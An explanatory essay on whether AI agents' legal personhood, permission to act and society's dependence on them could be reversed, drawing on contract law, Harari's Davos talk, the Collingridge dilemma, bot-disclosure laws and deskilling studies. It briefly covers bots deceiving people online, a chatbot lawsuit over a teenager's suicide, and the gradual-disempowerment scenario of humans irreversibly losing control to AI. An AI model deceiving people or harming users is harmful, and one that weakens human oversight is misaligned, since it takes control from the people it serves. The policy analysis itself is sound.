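# Whether the legal status of AI agents could be restricted or reversed once they are part of daily life

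## What legal status AI agents have, and what reversing it would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or signing up for services, with little step-by-step human direction. People and firms use agents to buy goods, negotiate terms and manage accounts. No known AI agent is a legal person in any country. Agents still make binding contracts, because statutes treat an agent's actions as those of the person or company using it. Some governments want to go further, and Argentina's has proposed a bill for companies run by AI.

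A society might later want to restrict AI agents or take back whatever legal status it had given them. How hard that would be depends on whether it was trying to cancel a legal status, stop an activity or learn to manage without a service. A government could finish one of these tasks without having begun the others.

### Legal persons, with and without minds

A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name, a status called legal personhood. This status can carry a full set of rights or only a few rights and duties, such as the power to own property and the duty to answer a lawsuit. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the two kinds of legal person that most legal systems recognise. Natural persons are human beings, who have the status because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human entities that the law has given certain rights and duties.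 They are mainly companies, but they also include temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador.

People can do business with a company even though it has no mind. Suppose forty investors pay for a bridge. If each owned a fortieth, they would have to redraft the deed whenever one of them died or sold a share, and the steel supplier would have to collect one bill from forty people. A company can own the bridge and owe the bill itself, and it continues to exist when a member dies. Forming a company usually also brings limited liability, the rule that owners lose at most what they put in, so creditors can reach only the company's assets. *Salomon v Salomon & Co* settled the separation between a company and its members in English law in 1897, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes in a comment on the Argentine proposal.

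Legal theorists disagree about what a company is as a legal person. Some treat it as shorthand for a web of agreements among its members, some as purely a creation of the state, and others as an entity that acquires interests and an identity of its own. If the state creates the legal person, a legislature can presumably abolish it, but if the person has some independent reality, removing its status needs a better reason than convenience. Chesterman finds this last view more popular with theorists and sociologists than with legislators and judges, and concludes that in practice recognition is still the state's to grant.

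Chesterman argues that most legal systems could also grant personhood to AI systems, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. His main worry is accountability. A court can find the people behind a company's decisions, whereas an AI system with its own personhood might shield the people who built it from liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person and injured someone, its manufacturer could tell the victim to sue the car, even though the car owns nothing.

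Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, which Chesterman dismisses as a publicity stunt. In the same year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing damage they caused. The request did not itself create a new kind of person. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea. In England, according to Trowers & Hamlins, AI is not a legal person and no proposal before Parliament would make it one.

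### How an agent's purchase binds its user

Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to keep her supplied with coffee beans within a weekly budget. One night the agent finds that stock is low, picks a wholesaler and orders 20 kilos. The wholesaler's software accepts the order while both owners are asleep. In contract law, courts look for an offer and an acceptance, each expressing somebody's will, but no person decided to buy these beans at this price.

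American law had an answer long before AI agents of this kind existed. It comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that takes effect only where a state enacts it. Every state except New York has done so, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program or other automated means that can start an action, or respond to an electronic message, without a person reviewing it. Section 14 has three rules:

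- Two electronic agents can form a contract between the people using them, even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms.
- An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract, as when the café owner types an order into the wholesaler's website herself.
- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* has the first two of these rules in almost identical words.

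According to the drafters' commentary, the necessary intention lies in the programming and use of the machine, so the café owner supplied her side of the assent by setting the agent to work. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the commentary, a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, because the agent is the person's tool, so the order is attributed to the café owner. One of the commentary's examples is very similar: a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when inventory data fall within set limits.

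Suppose the order should have been for 20 kilos but came out as 200. Section 10 lets an individual cancel an order after making a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and have had no benefit from them. That would help the café owner if she had typed the extra zero herself. If her agent added it, she has no such right and must rely on any error-checking procedure the two sides had agreed to use, or on the general law of mistake.

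It is not entirely clear how far these rules extend. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws assumed that an electronic agent could operate only within its preset programming. But it foresaw machines that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. An agent that chooses its own wholesaler and negotiates the price is the kind of machine it foresaw. The basic rule seems secure for such an agent, but less so when the agent makes a purchase far outside its owner's instructions.

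The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) designed its Model Law on Automated Contracting to cover less predictable systems. UNCITRAL adopted the text in July 2024, and it too needs enactment by a state. Its definition of an automated system explicitly includes systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input may give different outputs. Under article 5, a contract cannot be denied validity solely because there was no human review. Article 7 attributes a system's action by the procedure the parties have agreed or, if they have agreed none, to the person who uses the system to take that action.

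In the café's case, that person is almost certainly the owner. Under the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law, an action is attributed to whoever has the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The firm that hosts the AI model may have much to do with how the agent behaves, but the coffee was not ordered for its benefit. The action is still attributed to the owner if the result is unexpected, though states may add an optional article 8 for extreme cases. Under that article, the wholesaler could not rely on an order of two tonnes for a café with twelve tables if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that she did not. Otherwise the user carries the risk.

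The guide states explicitly that these rules do not change the agent's own status, and that automated systems are tools with no independent will or legal personality. It also separates attribution from liability. Once the order is attributed to the café owner, other law determines what she owes and whether she has a claim against the firm that supplied the agent.

Courts can reach a similar result for statements by an AI system. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused it. At British Columbia's small-claims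 tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal read the airline's defence as suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 including interest and fees. The case is a modest precedent because it concerned negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies, and the chatbot had concluded no contract. Air Canada also gave no reasons for its position, so the tribunal never had to answer a developed argument for treating software as a separate person.

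A California statute signed in October 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute is narrow, according to a Jones Walker article on Mondaq, because defendants can still contest causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

### Status, attribution and governance

These rules all let an agent's act have legal effects while the agent itself has no legal standing. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) analyzes this arrangement in three layers. Status concerns whether something is a legal person, with rights and standing. Attribution concerns whom the law treats as intending an act and being responsible for it. Governance covers how liability, regulation and insurance work in practice. In the café, the agent has no status, the law attributes the order to the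 owner, and a rule requiring her to cap the agent's spending or log its purchases would belong to governance.

Gervais and Nay base their case for keeping the layers apart on how the law uses intent. Courts have long judged intent without access to anyone's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man claimed he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm, and the court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. American courts convict companies of crimes by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew. Gervais and Nay argue that if intent is a device for assigning responsibility, the law can attach it to an AI agent's conduct and hold the agent's principal responsible, meaning the person or company on whose behalf it acts.

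The paper also tests how far an agent's conduct can drift from its instructions. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system despite missing software, blocked files and other faults. The agent never changed the goal, even when it gave up, but it did change its methods, sometimes starting again in another programming language. This was a single coding task, and the paper draws no conclusion about consciousness from it. The result gives reasons both for and against attributing the outcome to the principal, who chose the goal but may have had no idea how the agent would pursue it.

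That gap is the main difficulty for their approach. When one firm trained the model, another built the agent and a customer deployed it, the agent's act could be attributed to any of them, and courts, especially in criminal cases, are reluctant to punish anyone for an act that none of them foresaw. Personhood would not obviously help, since an agent without assets cannot compensate anyone. Gervais and Nay conclude that attribution achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood.

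If they are right, taking personhood away from agents would also change less than one might expect. Roman law offers a loose precedent. Chesterman cites scholars who compare AI systems to Roman slaves, who could trade without legal personality, using a fund (the *peculium*) that their master let them manage.

### What a society might want to reverse

**Legal personhood** is the simplest of the three to define and perhaps to undo. A legislature that granted it by statute can repeal the statute. But if an agent owned money, owed debts or had a lawsuit pending, the legislature must also name somebody to take these over, or creditors will lose out.

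**Permission to act** is what an AI agent may lawfully do for its principal, whether or not the agent is a legal person. To withdraw it, a state needs a ban, or a licence that only some agents or users can get, and a way to tell which orders came from agents. Contract statutes allow for such restrictions. The UNCITRAL Model Law does not affect rules on the design or use of automated systems, and its guide accepts that other laws may restrict these systems for reasons specific to them.

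Repealing the electronic-agent statutes would be a poor way to restrict agents. Section 14 confirms that a contract can result when the café's agent places an order, but the agent doesn't need that section to operate. If it were repealed, the agent could keep ordering beans, and the café owner would have a new argument for refusing to pay. A government that wants fewer agents in the market has reason to keep the attribution rules and regulate the people who use the agents.

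**Dependence** is how far people and institutions have lost the means or skills to do without an agent. No repeal or ban can remove it. Undoing it means rebuilding human capacity by training buyers, finding suppliers again and keeping channels open through which a person can place an order. A government can pay for this work or require it, but people still need time to learn. The starting point also matters. While UNCITRAL was preparing its Model Law, people used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and for dealings within agreed frameworks such as online platforms, though the drafters expected it to spread to more complex transactions.

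The café's purchasing agent could lose legal personhood and still have permission to act, and the café would rely on it as much as before. Suppose the state had made purchasing agents legal persons, and this one held $3,000 in its own account and owed the wholesaler for last week's beans. The legislature then repeals the law and transfers the money and the debt to the café owner. The following week the agent orders beans again, now in her name and with her money, and section 14 makes the order binding on her.

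Suppose a legislature ends AI agents' legal personhood, then forbids them to buy anything without a person's approval. A café owner whose agent orders her supplies can approve each order with a click. But if she dismissed her human buyer three years ago and no longer knows which wholesalers deliver or what beans should cost, she has little basis for refusing an order. To judge the orders, she would have to hire a buyer or relearn the trade. She could have done either at any time, even when the agent was a legal person and could buy freely.

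## Harari's deadline and the example of social media bots

The café owner could go back to a human buyer at any time, though it would take time and money. Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, argues that societies will not keep that freedom for long. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he told political and business leaders to decide now whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, because in ten years it would be too late. As evidence, he cited social media, where he thinks the chance to refuse has already passed.

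### The argument and its premises

Harari's talk, transcribed in Digital Watch Observatory's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), begins by distinguishing tools from agents. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, but Harari describes AI as a knife that can make that decision itself. He applies the distinction to legal persons. When Alphabet buys another firm, or a Hindu god brings a lawsuit in India, human executives, shareholders or trustees make the decision. Harari expects AI systems to manage bank accounts, file lawsuits and run corporations without humans making the decisions for them.

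He calls the bots on social media "functional persons". He doesn't define the term, but he seems to mean software that takes part in social life as a person would, whatever its legal status. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. AI systems can function as persons in some area of life without any law recognising them as persons.
2. Bots have done this on social media for at least a decade.
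3. Anyone who objected to it should have acted ten years ago.
4. AI systems will soon be able to function as persons in financial markets, courts and churches.
5. Events there will follow the same course as on social media, and take about as long.
6. A country that wants any influence over the outcome must therefore decide now.

Harari's ten-year deadline depends on the fifth step, but he never states it. He does describe two ways a country could lose control of the decision. One is pressure from abroad. Suppose the United States granted personhood to millions of AI systems, which then founded companies. A country that had refused to grant personhood would have to admit those companies or block them. If the companies came to dominate finance, blocking them could cut the country off from the American financial system.

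The other is a loss of understanding. In the discussion after the talk, Harari compared people to horses, which can see themselves being exchanged for gold coins but don't understand what money is. He said that in ten years, perhaps no human at Davos would understand a financial system that AI had redesigned. This form of dependence resembles what some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

The social media example is about permission to act, not about either of these or legal personhood. Bots post and send messages because platforms allow them to or fail to catch them. If anything, the example weakens the link between functioning as a person and becoming one in law, since by Harari's own count bots have functioned as persons for ten years without getting any closer to legal personhood.

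In July 2023, Harari still called for punishments, including jail, to stop bots from passing as people online, and compared fake people to counterfeit money (Fortune, 2023). By the timeline he gave at Davos, that proposal came seven years too late. In other fields, change may come sooner than he forecast. When Argentina's president proposed companies run by AI, Harari said he had not expected the moment to come within four months, according to the Russian outlet CNews (2026).

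### The Collingridge dilemma

The idea that control comes either too early or too late is much older than AI agents. Its best-known version is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once they know, control "has become costly and slow".

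Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or air pollution as social problems. Those problems are obvious today, but the changes are hard to make because of entrenchment, meaning that other technologies have come to depend on the car and would have to change with it. A town that wants fewer cars must also deal with the supermarket, the hospital and the suburbs, all built for people who drive.

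Collingridge's claim is weaker than Harari's. He did write that controlling a technology is "not rarely impossible", but he describes late-stage control as expensive and slow. A society that accepts the expense and delay may still get what it wants. For Harari's deadline to hold, control would have to become so expensive that no country would ever pay for it, and Harari gives no reason to expect that in ten years rather than five or forty.

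The two also disagree about prediction. Harari asks leaders to act on a forecast. Collingridge thought such forecasts hopeless early in a technology's life and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision highly corrigible if a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, and if the harm it does is small and easy to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that readers often reduce his advice to corrigibility. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment as it develops, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For the café owner, that might mean keeping a current list of wholesalers and remaining able to switch to another firm's agent.

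Collingridge's advice arguably supports Harari's conclusion about legal personhood even without Harari's forecast. Refusing to recognise AI systems looks like the easier decision to correct, because a legislature that refuses can change its mind next year, while one that has recognised them must first decide who takes over their property and debts.

However, Croy's criticism applies here. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, and people who cannot foresee a technology's harms cannot foresee that cost either. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. The certainty that mistakes will happen does not alone justify paying to guard against them, since they may be trivial. Croy concludes that Collingridge's approach requires some of the predictive ability that Collingridge says people lack.

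Croy's own solution is to treat ignorance as a matter of degree. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than they could have forecast those of the car in 1908. He recommends that some, though not necessarily all, of the options under development be easy to correct. AI agents seem closer to the electric car, because people have already seen what automated accounts do on social media.

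### California's bot law and the bots that remain

California regulated bots after they had spread. Its legislature passed a disclosure law in 2018, which took effect in July 2019. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *I Am Robot*, describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bars people from using a bot to deceive someone in California in order to sell something or influence a vote. It applies only if the user intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, and does so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable.

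The law therefore was never meant to remove bots. It does not cover a bot that argues about football while posing as a fan, or a sales bot that is clearly labelled. Cases are also hard to win because they require proof of intent, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) pointed out. The statute placed no duty on platforms, set no penalty of its own, and gave deceived people no right to sue under it. The firm expected public prosecutors to rely on California's general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

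The 2025 bill AB 410 was meant to close most of these gaps. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), it would have required anyone using a bot to make sure the bot disclosed what it was in its first message, whatever the subject, and answered truthfully if asked. It would also have let public prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation and removed the exemption for platforms. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, and Microsoft supported it, but it stalled in committee that August.

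California's legislature has since added restrictions for one type of service at a time. The state already required operators of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company, to disclose that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person might be misled. In September 2026, seven years after its first bot law took effect, it enacted a further law on customer service chatbots, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

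Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a broader duty. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. Like California's law, Article 50 allows bots but requires disclosure.

Platforms have gone further and removed accounts in large numbers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) cites figures from Meta, the owner of Facebook, for the last quarter of 2024. Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts and estimated that about 3% of accounts were fake at any given time, which would be 90 million on a network with three billion accounts. The number of bots could be lower because people run some of the fake accounts, and Meta can only estimate how many fake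 accounts it has missed.

Estimates of the share of Twitter accounts that were bots in 2022 ranged from 25% to 68%, so the true share was very uncertain. The committee also cites a figure that bots account for half of all internet activity, but this includes programs that copy web pages, so it is a poor guide to how many bots pose as people on social media.

The committee describes two studies that provide better evidence on concealment. In one, researchers used AI models to create social media accounts that broke the platforms' rules, and the platforms neither detected nor removed them. In the other, most of about 1,000 participants could not tell posts by people from posts by bots.

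Harari is right that nobody has got rid of the bots, but it is much less clear that acting ten years earlier would have helped. Most large platforms already have rules against bots, and the test accounts survived because the platforms could not identify them. Anyone enforcing a ban passed in 2016 would have had the same trouble identifying bots, and would have had to keep up with each improvement in the bots' writing since then.

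Markets and courts differ from social media in how they check identity. A bank has to establish who its customer is before it opens an account, and a court needs a claimant it can name. These checks would make it fairly easy to refuse an AI system that applied in its own name, even at a late stage. They would do little about an agent using its owner's account, such as the café owner's, because the customer is real and has passed the check. It therefore looks more feasible to restrict legal personhood late than to restrict permission to act.

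People also depend less on social media bots than on customer service chatbots. Few users would miss a bot that had pretended to be a stranger with opinions, so their resistance is not what keeps such bots on social media. The Senate committee quotes a 2022 forecast that chatbots would be the main customer service channel for roughly a quarter of organisations by 2027. Those organisations would need staff and telephone lines before they could manage without chatbots, and the example of social media bots offers almost no guidance on how hard that would be.

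### Australia's age limit

Australia has placed a much stricter restriction on human users, long after social media became part of daily life. Since December 2025, platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding social media accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Facebook had opened to the general public in 2006, so teenagers had been using such services for almost two decades. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had deactivated, removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

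The number is for accounts, not children. One child may have held several accounts, and a child who lost one may have opened another with a false age or borrowed a parent's. The number therefore does not show how many under-16s stopped using social media, or whether those who stopped were better off. The closures are still evidence against any general rule that the law cannot restrict a practice after ten years of use. Parliament withdrew a permission that millions of people were using, and the companies closed accounts within weeks.

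Two features of the Australian law may explain why it moved faster than California's. It puts the duty on a small number of large companies, which the state can find and fine, whereas California's law applies to each user of a bot and exempts the platform. The Australian law also requires no proof that anyone meant to deceive. Platforms must still work out who is under 16, but a regulator can judge the steps they take without tracing every child.

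### Who is responsible, and what else to do

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects that Harari's framing hides the companies responsible. Saying that bots "have been operating as functional persons" leaves out the firms that built them, the customers who ran them and the platforms that profited from the traffic. If leaders think of AI systems as immigrants, as Harari proposed at Davos, they may focus on how to treat the systems instead of regulating the businesses responsible for them. Harari did acknowledge a corporate role when he warned that the "AI immigrants" would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States.

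Recent litigation supports Bender's emphasis. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Bruce Schneier (2026) recounts a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Her fourteen-year-old son had taken his own life after months of chats with the company's bot. Character.AI asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that it provided a service, which would put it outside the law on defective products. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument. The company had tried to avoid liability without claiming that its chatbot was a person, and the court could rule on the company's arguments without deciding what the chatbot was.

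The Assembly committee proposed a similar shift in AB 410. As introduced, the bill required "a bot" to disclose its identity. The committee's amendments placed that duty on the person using the bot, who can pay a fine. If Bender is right, late restrictions are more feasible than Harari suggests, since governments already know how to regulate companies. But her point does not address dependence, because customers may be unable to do without a service even if a court can hold its supplier fully responsible.

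Heather Alexander, who writes about legal identity, accepts much of Harari's diagnosis but thinks he offers no remedy. Her piece for Future of Citizenship, *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, responds to a Davos interview in which she says he asked for such a ban, though he posed the matter as a question and clearly leaned towards refusing legal personhood. She argues that legal personality exists to spread risk across a group of people. For example, as president of her condominium's board, she can have a new staircase installed, usually without being personally liable. She thinks the status fits an AI system badly because an AI system is not a group of people.

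Refusing AI agents legal status still leaves the problem of who to blame when they cause harm. Alexander compares AI to the *deodand* of medieval law, an object treated as guilty of the harm it caused, such as a bale of hay that fell on someone's head. Modern law blames the owner of the hay or the barn instead. She thinks this works less well for something that acts with growing independence, and that anyone who wants a ban must first propose an alternative.

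For contracts, at least, the attribution rules already supply one, since they bind the café owner without making her agent a person. Alexander's challenge is stronger where an agent causes harm that neither its user nor its maker could have foreseen. She also says that courts can take legal personality away at any time. If it were that easy, Harari's deadline would matter much less for personhood, though it could still apply to permission and dependence.

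Jacy Reese Anthis shares Harari's urgency but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies the moral status of AI and animals. In *It's Time to Prepare for AI Personhood* (The Guardian, 2025), four months before the Davos talk, he argued that digital minds could soon take part in the social contract and that people should develop a framework for their personhood. He compared the arrival of sentient AI to living alongside a new apex species.

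The disagreement between Harari and Anthis depends on whether AI systems could have minds. Harari said at Davos that AIs are "obviously not persons" and that there is no evidence that they feel anything. On that view, refusing them legal personhood early wrongs no one. If Anthis is right that sentient AI may come soon, refusal could wrong the systems, and a society that had built its economy on owning them might also find the decision hard to reverse.

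## Proposals to remove agents that people depend on

A café owner, her wholesaler and her bank can each hand a little more work to AI agents under existing law, and each may benefit. Some researchers fear that if enough work is handed over, people won't be able to take it back, and others want companies to hold back the most autonomous systems before that can happen. Some of the best measurements of whether people lose the ability to work without AI come from hospitals.

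### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People deliberately control these institutions by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people's labour and consent. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

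In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and she can afford it because somebody pays for her work too. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, households would no longer receive that money as wages, and producers would have less reason to make what households want.

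States depend on people as well. Tax collection relies on most people paying without being forced, and a government that orders its police to break up a protest needs officers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue and can neglect its citizens. The comparison supports their argument but doesn't prove it, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that developed while a state needed its citizens may outlast that need.

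Employers have several reasons to replace people with AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight may be slower and more expensive than their rivals. Training a person takes years, but a company can copy software for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for staff but not for agents. Each replacement can make sense to the firm and can happen without any AI system seeking power or breaking a law.

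The replacement can also begin before agents are good at the job, through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects agents to do all purchasing won't train as a buyer, and a wholesaler who expects the same won't take on a trainee. The café owner then finds fewer buyers to hire, which gives her another reason to use an agent.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may not correct each other. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend part of the profit on lobbying against restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" and might even end in human extinction, but they believe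 that governments and researchers can still prevent this.

The extreme version requires AI to replace people in almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while agents still did some jobs badly, employers and states would go on needing people for those jobs, and the people would keep some leverage.

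A single business can become dependent on AI far less capable than an agent that could run a police force. A café, for example, can lose its ability to buy beans without an agent. Such dependence is enough to make a restriction painful, and the claim that it occurs is much easier to test than a claim about agents running police forces.

### Why markets may not prevent it

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why firms' self-interest may not prevent harmful dependence on agents. They wrote their report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, for the Australian government at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Arrangements run entirely by agents can be faster and more efficient than those that include a person, so competition favours them. The resulting harms include the loss of dignified work and of people's control over their own lives. Because these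 are not economic losses, a company that assesses its own risks barely notices them.

Reid and colleagues give the subject one paragraph and place it outside their report's scope, so this is an argument rather than a finding, and it covers only some of the harm. A wholesaler that dismisses its last order clerk risks being unable to sell anything when its software fails, and a careful firm can estimate the cost of that risk. But the firm may assume that it could hire a clerk from somewhere else, and if every wholesaler assumes this, there may be no clerks left to hire.

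Industry caution about letting AI agents make payments eased in less than a year. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, February 2025) reported that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. In January 2026, according to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some customers of two large banks authorise an AI agent to complete purchases. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

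AI also appears to be writing more of the software that agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If people had to maintain those tools without AI, they might be working with code that no person had written.

These figures measure supply, not dependence. A bank customer who lets an agent buy a train ticket can still buy the next one herself. Counting agents would be even less informative. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. Measuring dependence would require knowing how many firms could still do the work if their agents stopped.

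### Who would restrict agents, and how far

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face want developers not to build fully autonomous systems. They rank systems by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. The café examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | What the model controls | In the café |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing that the program does next | The program displays the model's summary of the stock list |
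| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program follows | The model judges that stock is low, and the program emails the owner |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model picks a wholesaler and quantity for an order form |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | The model checks stock, compares prices and places the order |
| Fully autonomous agent | The whole process, including new code that it writes and runs | The model writes and runs its own program for trading beans with other cafés |

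Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the last level, at which a system writes and runs new code. Such a system can create security holes that its developers never foresaw. At the first four levels, developers decide which code a system can use and can block dangerous connections. The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

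Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could teach people about human intelligence, or that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be autonomous by nature and could help fight climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over AGI.

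The proposal would do little about dependence. It would allow multi-step agents such as the café's purchasing agent, which is already capable enough for the owner to dismiss her buyer. It may also cover some products already in use. The paper defines full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a test environment seems to be permitted, while one with free access to the internet arguably isn't. Companies already use agents to develop software that is in service. If any of those agents are fully autonomous by this definition, the proposal would mean withdrawing them, and the paper does not describe how to do that.

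In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised in March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls for hard, global limits that would hold AI's general capability at about the human level. His target is AGI, which he defines by a combination of three properties, including high autonomy and high generality. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology.

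Under these limits, companies could still build AI for medicine, research and consumer products. People could also decide to go beyond the limits later, after a global discussion and with strong safety guarantees. That would keep the decision easy to correct, as Collingridge advised. But an agent of human-level ability or less can replace a human buyer, so Aguirre's limits would not change the café's dependence.

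Kulveit and colleagues list measures that come closer to restricting agents already in use. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in certain fields, and stop AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets. They could also tax AI revenue and use the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The ban on owning assets concerns legal personhood, while most of the others concern permission to act. The subsidy addresses dependence most directly, because it would pay for people to keep doing the work.

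Most proposals would prevent companies from developing or deploying certain systems, and few, if any, would remove systems already in use. Aguirre's concrete plan is for preventing AGI. Aguirre, Mitchell and colleagues, and Kulveit and colleagues do not explain how a government would remove agents that hospitals, banks or shops could not easily do without, including who would take over the work, in what order, or how long the change would take. Companies have withdrawn individual AI systems, but they usually switched to another product or went back to staff they still had.

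A government that tried to remove agents would find some much more easily than others. Reid and colleagues describe open networks where many agents have no verifiable identity and nobody has the authority to shut them all down. They warn that identity systems and emergency stops will become "expensive or impossible to retrofit" once large numbers of agents operate there. Banks and hospitals have addresses and regulators, so a removal order would reach their agents first, even though the public might miss those agents most.

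### Lost skills: evidence from colonoscopy

A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the large bowel in which the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. With computer-aided detection, AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The software is not an agent, since it takes no action of its own, but it allows a fairly clean test of skill because the same doctors work both with and without it. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

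In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the AI software came into routine use. The doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

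The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. The researchers had expected experience to offer more protection.

But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so something else may have changed between the periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload in comments that Science Media Centre Spain (2025) published. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and busier doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when doctors work without it, as HMP Global Learning Network reported.

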